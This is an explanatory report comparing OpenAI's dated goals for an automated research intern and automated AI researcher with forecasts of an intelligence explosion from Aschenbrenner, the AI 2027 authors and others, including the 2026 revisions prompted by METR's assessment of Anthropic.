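# Frontier AI companies' targets for automated AI researchers, compared with forecasts of an intelligence explosion from 2027

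## What is being forecast and what is being promised

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. AI systems already do part of this work, and some forecasters expect them to do nearly all of it soon. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He expected AI to improve itself very fast after that. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later set a target of an automated research intern by September 2026, which it says it has met, and another of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Do the companies' schedules and the work AI now does inside them support the 2024 forecast?

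The idea behind the forecast dates from 1964, when I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. A related term is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve their successors and people do less and less of the work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recounts this history. According to the report, some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop in the way AI companies now use their own models, while others consider this about as momentous as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

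Aschenbrenner was making a forecast, while OpenAI was setting itself a goal, which it can redefine, postpone or declare met. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the dates "plausible" when he announced them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI has not promised an intelligence explosion either. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that announced the intern, gives reasons for automating research but says they do not make rapid recursive self-improvement something the company should necessarily pursue.

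### Tasks, jobs and explosions

Arguments about these dates often conflate three claims: that AI does many research tasks, that AI can do a researcher's whole job, and that AI research then accelerates itself until progress explodes. OpenAI's intern target is about the first, since the company defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its March 2028 target is for a system that can do the whole job. Aschenbrenner forecast both a system of that kind and an intelligence explosion.

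Machines can do tasks that account for most of a sector's output and still be unable to do the jobs of the people who run it. *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, uses farming as an example. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors, harvesters and other farm machines, but they would fall by 100% without farmers, because the machines would sit unused.

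Cotra uses the term "adequacy" for the point at which AI can make any headway alone. At "parity", losing the AI would slow a field more than losing the people would, and at "supremacy", removing the people would speed up the work. In April 2026, Cotra guessed that AI research had not yet reached adequacy. Cotra expected that teams of agents (AI models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster) would get stuck within weeks if left to do all of a company's research. Cotra held this guess loosely because no company would hand over its research as soon as AI could barely do it, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra's bar for full automation is much higher. If the leading AI company fired its entire technical staff, its progress would have to slow by less than 25%.

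AI could keep taking over research tasks for a long time without taking over the whole job. Toner and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. They name the first after Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up some parts of a system helps less and less because the remaining parts limit its overall speed. If AI writes all the code and runs all the experiments but people still have to think up the research programmes, research can go only as fast as those people do. The second is an "expanding pie", in which researchers who hand over one task keep finding that further progress needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research might then go very fast with people still at the centre of it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) makes AI's effect on a research field depend on the share of tasks it performs,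 its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. If the bottlenecks are strong, AI could perform a large share of the tasks and still have little effect on the field's progress.

Even if AI can do the whole job of AI research, progress explodes only if each round of improvement yields enough to drive a bigger round after it. That may not happen, because automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas, and the easiest ideas would be found first. Toner and colleagues call this outcome a "fizzle": research becomes more and more automated while capabilities level off fairly early. Even forecasters known for predicting an explosion have allowed for this outcome. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied a widely read scenario of April 2025, gives November 2027 as its central date for an AI vastly better than the best human researcher at AI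 research. Its central date for an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task is April 2028, but the range around that date runs past 2100.

The claims need not come true in order, either. A company could double its rate of progress while all its researchers still had work to do. In a May review of a risk report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, METR (2026) objected, among other things, that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI R&D is fully automated.

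This makes evidence hard to interpret. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggle with a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic takes this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software around the model and expects a quick fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, the person who expects fast progress sees it accelerating, and the sceptic replies that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. The workshop report concludes that new data may fail to settle the dispute in advance. That seems right if the data only count automated tasks. Which tasks they are matters more, because a sceptic would find it hard to explain away AI that could choose its own research questions well.

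### How an idea gets into a model

At most leading AI companies, two kinds of staff drive research. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and fix bugs. The roles overlap, and the division in the table below, adapted from Toner and colleagues, is rough. In the table's invented example, a team wonders whether a different mix of training text would make its next model better at mathematics.

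| Stage | In the example | Mostly whose work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Pick the text mix, out of dozens of ideas, as the one worth testing | Scientist |
| Designing an experiment | Plan two small models, one for each mix, and fix the tests that will compare them | Scientist |
| Writing the code | Build the new dataset and the programs that train and test both models | Engineer |
| Running it | Start the training on a computing cluster, watch for crashes and restart what fails | Engineer |
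| Analysing the result | Work out whether the difference in scores is real, a fluke or a bug | Both |
| Deciding what enters the main training run | Judge whether a gain in small models will hold in a far larger and costlier one | Scientist |

A good idea does not improve the final model if the code has a bug or the last decision is wrong. OpenAI similarly observes that capabilities advance in its own research when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

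The stages take very different amounts of time. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, interviewed AI researchers who described their work as a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. They formed hypotheses quickly and implemented them slowly, though both steps were crucial. AI could therefore do the work that fills most of a researcher's hours while people still chose the question and made the decision about the main training run. Figures for hours saved or code written are poor measures of how far AI has taken over those two stages.

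Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has since provided a much finer list, which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The title refers to O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement. A 3 means that AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and a 4 means that it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The ratings are subjective, and the list describes research as people do it now, so it includes work that automated researchers might skip, such as writing memos to one another. Still, it gives companies and outsiders a common vocabulary, and OpenAI has used the six headings to sort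 its own researchers' use of agents.

### Measuring progress and AI's part in it

Aschenbrenner's forecast extrapolates effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which achieve the same ability with less compute.

Suppose a company trains its new model with three times the compute of the last one, using new methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. The new model is as good as one trained with the old methods on nine times the compute, so effective compute has grown ninefold. That is just under one order of magnitude (OOM), a tenfold increase. Aschenbrenner's trend lines rise by about this much each year. A talk abstract on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) puts growth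 at roughly half an OOM a year from compute and another half from algorithms.

The same unit can measure the size of an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner envisaged a decade's worth of algorithmic progress, more than five OOMs, within a year or less. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of about six OOMs of effective compute in the first year after full automation, equivalent to a millionfold increase in compute, if people go as fast as they can. Epoch AI points out that nobody knows how much effective compute an automated researcher requires, so forecasters who use this measure have to set the threshold by intuition.

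Two further terms, often confused, describe AI's contribution. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress runs than it would without AI's help. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra pictures labour uplift as a time-warp bubble around each researcher, who gets through many days of thinking, reading and typing while one day passes outside. The computing cluster is outside the bubble, so an experiment that needed a week of computing still needs a week, and new chips arrive no sooner. AI progress therefore speeds up by less than the researchers do, and by Cotra's estimate much less.

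The evidence for the two numbers also differs. Estimates of labour uplift often come from asking researchers how much AI helps them, and METR warned in its May review that earlier work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Estimating a progress multiplier requires a record of how capable successive models were, and an argument about how much of any speed-up is due to AI. One such record is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI, and OpenAI reported on its own version in November, in a second post titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Such an index shares the faults of its component tests, and Toner and colleagues note that current tests contain very few "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions and no clear measure of success.

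### Chronology

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
- April 2025: A group of forecasters publishes the AI 2027 scenario. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gives a substantial chance that by 2027 a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The group releases a revised model that December.
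- October 2025: Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announce the goals for September 2026 and March 2028 on a livestream, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports.
- 6 September 2026: OpenAI says that it has reached the intern goal. At about the same time Pachocki calls on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.
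- 5 November 2026: METR publishes an outside assessment of Anthropic. AP (2026) reports its main finding, that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.
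- March 2028: OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

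## The forecasts of an intelligence explosion starting around 2027

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts its forecast from the gap between two OpenAI models. GPT-2, from 2019, could just about string together a few plausible sentences, while GPT-4, from 2023, outscored most high-school students on their own exams. Aschenbrenner compared this to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student in four years. He expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, which could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this he meant models as smart as people with PhDs or other experts, able to work beside people as colleagues. AI research is one of the jobs such a model could do.

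### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measured these jumps in effective compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as for GPT-2, an increase of about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Over a decade and a half, training compute grew more slowly, by about half an order of magnitude a year, mostly because companies spent more. Aschenbrenner thought that another two orders of magnitude by the end of 2027 were very likely and that three were plausible, although three would require a cluster costing more than $100 billion.

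Algorithms had improved at about the same rate. The best data came from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2021, researchers cut the compute they needed for a given score by about half an OOM a year. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty, partly because the leading companies had stopped publishing their gains. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that algorithms would add two OOMs between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a range of one to three.

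Half an OOM a year from each of the two sources adds up to four OOMs in four years. Aschenbrenner's headline figure was five OOMs, a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, which is somewhat above the trend. Three OOMs of compute instead of two would make up the difference.

Aschenbrenner expected further gains from what he called "unhobbling", which means making fairly simple changes to bring out abilities that users can't easily get at in a newly trained model. Developers can train the model on people's ratings of its answers, let it reason in writing before it answers, or give it tools. He expected these changes to turn chatbots into agents that companies could use much like remote employees. His chart of effective compute leaves these gains out, so this part of the forecast depends more on judgement than on a trend line.

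Aschenbrenner also wrote that a shortage of text could break the trend. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large public copy of the web contained only about 30 trillion without duplicates. Training on the same text again helps only for a while. He wrote that without a new approach, progress would plateau however much the companies spent, but he expected them to find one. A person learns from a mathematics textbook by working through problems and getting feedback, and he thought that models which practised in a similar way could learn much more from the same material. His evidence for this was partly the optimism of people in the industry, and he acknowledged that the data shortage made the forecast less certain.

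Recent progress supported Aschenbrenner's forecast. When researchers released MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of it, and professional forecasters expected slow progress. The best models solved half of it by mid-2022 and over 90% by the time Aschenbrenner wrote. But trends in effective compute don't show how much of it a model needs to do a particular job. Aschenbrenner estimated this by comparing models to schoolchildren, a comparison he called difficult and flawed. He also acknowledged that GPT-4 was much better than smart high-school students at some tasks and unable to do others. A researcher's job includes both kinds of task, so after another jump of the same size, a model could excel at most of the work but still be unable to do the whole job.

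### Why AI research would be enough

In "From AGI to Superintelligence", the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that AI only has to automate AI research to change the world quickly. He was replying to sceptics, who often object that it would first have to do nearly everything, including physical work. AI researchers do all of their work on a computer. Robots and automated biology laboratories could come later, with automated researchers helping to build them. AI research is also the job that AI companies understand best and have the most to gain from automating.

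Aschenbrenner added that some of the biggest advances of the previous decade were simple. One was to add a layer's input back to its output, and another was to correct a mistake in earlier work on how model performance changes with scale. These examples may make research look easier than it is, because an idea that fits in one line of code can still be hard to pick out from hundreds of equally short ones that don't work.

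His case for an explosion depends on the number of researchers. He estimated that by 2027 a leading company might have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and soon afterwards to run them at ten or more times human speed. When he made the estimate, a leading company had a few hundred researchers. The company could train one automated researcher and copy it, and the copies could read every paper in the field and learn from one another's experiments.

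Aschenbrenner claimed that a millionfold increase in research effort would make algorithmic progress ten times faster, fitting a decade of progress into a year, and he considered even that conservative. He assumed a speedup so much smaller than the increase in effort to allow for bottlenecks, chiefly the compute that researchers need for experiments.

He also considered that ideas may get harder to find. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years. Over a similar period, he estimated, a leading company's research staff had grown perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain in efficiency lets a company run a hundred times as many automated researchers, and the next hundredfold gain takes only ten times as much effort, each round of progress supplies more researchers than the next one needs. Even if the process eventually slowed to a halt, he argued,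 the initial jump from hundreds of researchers to 100 million would yield several orders of magnitude of progress. He acknowledged that this calculation is rough. It attributes the whole improvement to researchers, though some of it probably came from the much greater computing power companies were buying in those years.

Aschenbrenner reported a friend's objection to the idea that more researchers would greatly speed up progress, and called it perhaps the most compelling he had heard. The friend, James Bradbury, noted that at least tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, compared with perhaps a thousand people doing the research that matters inside the leading companies, yet the academics contribute little to progress. His explanation was that they don't have enough compute. A hundred million automated researchers sharing a company's existing compute might be limited in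 the same way.

Aschenbrenner replied that only a few thousand academics were good enough to count, and that until recently most of the field had not worked on language models. Those who did lacked the companies' accumulated knowledge, so they often worked on the wrong problems or tested their ideas against badly tuned baselines. They also couldn't copy themselves or spend the equivalent of a decade checking their code. He pointed out that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but did not seem to be improving its algorithms much faster.

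This reply shows that academics are a poor stand-in for automated researchers, but not that automated researchers would get ten times as much out of the same chips. Aschenbrenner based that figure mainly on his own judgement and on conversations with colleagues, who agreed that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments could cut the compute for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

### The staged path

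Aschenbrenner's main forecast is AGI in 2027 and superintelligence (AI vastly smarter than people) in 2028. He also gave a slower forecast because he expected the last part of a researcher's job to be harder to automate than the rest.

| Period | What AI can do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Roughly an engineer's job, with blind spots in other areas | Work goes 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and progress gradually begins to accelerate |
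| 2027/28 | Over 90% of research, with some human bottlenecks left | Progress goes at least 3 times as fast |
| 2028/29 | All of it | Progress goes at least 10 times as fast and leads to superintelligence |

The slower version is the fairest part of the essay to test, because it has dates and numbers and already allows for some of the bottlenecks that critics raise. But its figure for 2026/27 describes how fast people work, which is closer to labour uplift, while its later figures describe how fast AI progresses. A company whose researchers got twice as much done in late 2026 would therefore be on Aschenbrenner's path even if its models were improving only slightly faster than before, and one whose overall progress had doubled because of AI would be ahead of that path.

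The dates are also imprecise. A period written as "2026/27" could reasonably run to the end of 2027, so only the deadline for the earliest stage can have passed by December 2026. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Aschenbrenner forecast the tenfold acceleration "by 2028" and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

In the essay's introduction, he stated flatly that AI would be smarter than its readers by the end of the decade. He was more careful about AI doing a researcher's work by 2027, calling it "strikingly plausible", which doesn't specify a probability. He thought the difficulty of automating the last part of the job would probably delay full automation by only a couple of years. He was more confident about what would follow. Once AI researchers were fully automated, he wrote, the "mainline expectation" should be vastly superhuman AI within a year, or at most a few years. Most of his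 argument would survive if full automation arrived in 2029, but it would be much weaker if full automation arrived in 2027 and progress then continued at its old pace.

### AI 2027

Ten months later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how models at a fictional company, OpenBrain, improve from ordinary coding assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, the group of forecasters behind the scenario. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), his co-author Eli Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even when each detail is unlikely.

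The most important milestone after the superhuman coder is the superhuman AI researcher, which can also do the rest of a company's AI research, including deciding what to try. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a company called OpenBrain uses each model to help build the next one. In early 2026 its AI assistants speed up algorithmic progress by 50%. Knowt's study notes on the scenario, also titled *AI 2027*, list the later steps. In January 2027 a model called Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. In March, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it at 30 times human speed. Progress rises only to four times the normal rate, because the company doesn't have enough compute to test everything the copies can write. In mid-2027 progress reaches ten times the normal rate, and the company goes on to build Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher.

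These multipliers apply to algorithmic progress. If algorithms and compute each contribute half of normal progress, quadrupling the rate of algorithmic progress while compute grows as before makes overall progress two and a half times as fast. Comparing the scenario with a measurement of a real company therefore requires knowing whether the measurement covers algorithmic or overall progress.

The authors dated the superhuman coder partly by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. To date the later milestones, they estimated how long people alone would need to get from one to the next, then allowed for the speed-up from the AI available along the way. For instance, a gap that people would take four years to close would take about five months at ten times the pace.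 The resulting dates depend mostly on two guesses, the length of the gap and the size of the speed-up. Nobody had ever observed either, and a modest change to both can lengthen the forecast from months to years.

*AI 2027* reaches a threefold speed-up in January 2027 and a tenfold one by the middle of that year, while the slower path in Aschenbrenner's essay reaches them in 2027/28 and 2028/29. The two also differ on how much partial automation would help. Aschenbrenner expected human researchers to remain a major bottleneck until AI could do the whole job, so even very good assistants would speed up progress relatively little. In *AI 2027*, a system that has mastered only coding makes algorithmic progress four times as fast while people still direct the research. If the scenario is right about this, a large acceleration could come well before an automated AI researcher does.

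The title *AI 2027* misled many people about when its authors expected an intelligence explosion. *Introducing AI 2027*, which the blogger and co-author Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten the day the scenario came out, gave their actual views. When the project began in the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027, meaning he thought it as likely to come before that date as after. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, and the other authors had later ones. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, the one he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures they considered possible.

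*Comments on AI 2027* records that one early critic found this very odd. The accompanying forecasts gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for a superhuman coder, so the critic complained that the authors expected their warning to look false just before people needed it. The reply was that 2027 was roughly the modal year for each forecaster, and that the people with the 2028 and 2033 medians had not written the scenario. A 2027 mode is consistent with later medians, because a long tail of late dates can put the median well after the most likely single year. But the critic still has a point, because most readers take a date in a title to be the date the authors expect.

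### How the authors changed their dates

The group has since revised its dates repeatedly, both earlier and later. It has also changed the milestone it reports. In its later model, it adopted the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder. The November 2026 revision focuses on the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would rather keep than all of its human researchers.

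| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

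The forecast dates got later during 2025. In May, after feedback on the original model, Lifland made changes that noticeably lengthened his timelines, according to a note added to AI 2027's timelines forecast. When the group replaced that model in December, some news articles misread how much the authors' forecasts had changed. In January 2026 they published a clarification, which Longterm Wiki preserves, showing that their medians had shifted gradually.

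In April 2026, the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median went from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. They concluded in February that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than they had predicted, while its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than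 predicted. They doubted that any company had done a training run much bigger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

The forecasters' result on time horizons depended heavily on which prediction they compared progress with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of their original model predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the curve they had shown readers, which contained an error.

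At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so they adjusted this to mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

A single average can hide how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion. A criticism published on the blog Second Thoughts is that, by the authors' own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. The 65% figure mainly reflected other things, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Kokotajlo replied that the companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's. That is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a product can sell well without making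 its developer's research much faster. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already acknowledged that the research speed-up was behind the scenario, mainly because they now thought AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote it.

### From time horizons to uplift

By August the group wanted a better way to date the automated coder. Nobody knew what time horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to coding uplift, the labour uplift of a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they tracked uplift minus 1 and assumed that it doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now *U*, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *A*, and the doubling time is *d*, then

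time to an automated coder = *d* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. If the doubling time applies to the amount by which uplift exceeds 1, that amount takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which points to the spring of 2028.

The formula's inputs are uncertain. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 adds about a year to Kokotajlo's date.

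Extrapolations from companies' revenue and from time horizons, which also used the authors' other guesses, gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all the extrapolations. The authors also acknowledged they could have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

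His colleagues trusted the model less. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and for data that might be hard to get. He had done the same in 2025, choosing 2030 for a superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028, and he felt that events had since supported him. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

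The August update also clarified that the dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without any slowdown that governments or companies might choose. Someone who expects such a slowdown could accept the whole analysis and still give much later dates.

### The November 2026 revision

Three months later the group revised its forecasts again, by much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

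The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They estimated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In every previous grading, they had judged progress to be behind the scenario. In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

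They then tried several ways of turning the new figure into a date:

- They extended the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, in a straight line. This gave July or September 2027, even without any further acceleration.
- They extrapolated how much Anthropic's staff said AI was helping them, which gave mid-2028.
- They extended Anthropic's own chart of how far it had automated its research tasks, which gave late 2027.
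- They went back to their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had already sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. This gave a median of February 2027. Adding a requirement that the speed-up had been 1.2 times in May pushed the date later.

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods are not independent, because they draw largely on evidence about one company, much of it from the company itself. The February 2027 date is the least reliable. It rests on the few simulated futures that matched an event to which the model had assigned less than a 4% chance, and there is no particular reason to trust what such unusual futures show next. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made mistakes, though they thought it very unlikely that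 any mistake would overturn the main result.

The straight-line extrapolation is harder to dismiss because it assumes only that Anthropic's recent pace continues, not that an explosion occurs. But it depends on research taste, which is one of the hardest parts of a researcher's job to measure. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at it. The tasks behind those results had checkable answers, but much of the judgement that goes into choosing a research programme can't be checked in that way.

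The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revision went in the right direction but somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and said it would be surprising not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI first described how fast they were moving.

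Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly accept that AI may become superhuman at building AI. They doubt that such a system could quickly outdo experts in other fields, where good data are scarce and slow to collect, and METR's assessment did not address that question. Tadepalli's argument weakens the forecast of AI that can automate all white-collar work more than it weakens the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. Tadepalli also suspected that extra compute for experiments had driven part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution was smaller than 1.7 times, and the forecast date for a superhuman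 AI researcher should also be later.

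## What OpenAI and other companies say they will build, and by when

Unlike forecasters, AI companies can commit money, chips and staff to making AI do a researcher's job by a given date. OpenAI has given the most specific dates of any leading company and has kept the same dates since October 2025. But it has changed its description of what it will have built by then several times, and some versions would be much easier to achieve than others.

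### The October 2025 livestream

OpenAI (2025) presented its research goals on a livestream on 28 October 2025. Pachocki said the company was planning for AI research interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of compute. He said it wanted a "fully automated AI researcher", a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously, by March 2028. Altman wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

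Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, although OpenAI was organising its work around them. Altman said the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before". The Information still described the dates as a very specific prediction, and said an automated AI researcher had long been the ultimate goal for companies like OpenAI. A company that wants something this much has reasons to announce an ambitious date even if it isn't confident of meeting it.

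Pachocki explained the goals in terms of time horizon, which he put at about five hours for OpenAI's models, citing their results in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. If the "few days" in OpenAI's definition of the intern means three eight-hour days, the time horizon had to grow from 5 hours to 24 in eleven months, a little over two doublings. Another 18 months at the same rate would bring it to about 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work.

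OpenAI didn't present a calculation like this rough one, which suggests that the 2028 goal needs no sudden leap if the trend continues and applies to research. The second condition is doubtful because contest problems are short, precisely stated and easy to mark, while a two-month research project may turn out to be about the wrong question.

OpenAI did not define an automated AI researcher on the livestream. Asked when AGI would arrive, Altman said the term had become hugely overloaded. He thought it more useful to announce a goal of having a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and "define what that means". That is a good reason to prefer the newer term only if OpenAI goes on to define it.

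### People in charge

In a March 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki described the intern as a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days. The 2028 system would consist of many agents, and he expected it to amount to "a whole research lab in a data center". People would still be in charge and set the goals.

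He also described his own use of AI, six months before the intern was due. A year earlier he had written all his code by hand, without even autocomplete. By then, AI could finish over a weekend an experiment that would once have taken him a week to code. But he would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", and he still designed complex systems himself. In the terms OpenAI used later, AI was already doing some of an intern's work for him.

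In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) named an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. The other two were to accelerate the economy and give everyone a personal AGI. They described the researcher as a system that can "accelerate and increasingly automate the research process itself" while people can still steer it and hold it to account. They also reported an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers".

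The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* described this as a retreat from fully autonomous research by 2028. The wording supports that interpretation. By June, OpenAI had replaced its October goal with a belief about what may happen, and "fully automated" with "a significant fraction", which could mean 30% of the work or 90%.

One reason to call the June plan a clarification is that OpenAI had not previously promised to remove people from research. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, its report on the livestream, described a "fully autonomous" researcher. Pachocki himself said that the system would be fully automated and would deliver projects autonomously. A system can carry out a project without help even if people chose the project, and by March he had said outright that people would set the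 goals.

The October and June statements also measure different things. Pachocki had described what one system would be able to do, while the "significant fraction" is a share of the work done at OpenAI. A company could have a system that completes whole projects and still assign it only half of the company's research, because it wants people to understand and control the rest. AI could also write nearly all the code and run nearly all the experiments, which is a significant fraction of research by most measures, without being able to take a single project from idea to result.

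The June plan clarified OpenAI's position on human control but scaled back what the company expects to have by March 2028. An AI that cannot complete a project alone could meet the June description but not the October one. Nothing suggests that Altman and Pachocki had become less optimistic about the technology. In the same plan, they wrote that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years.

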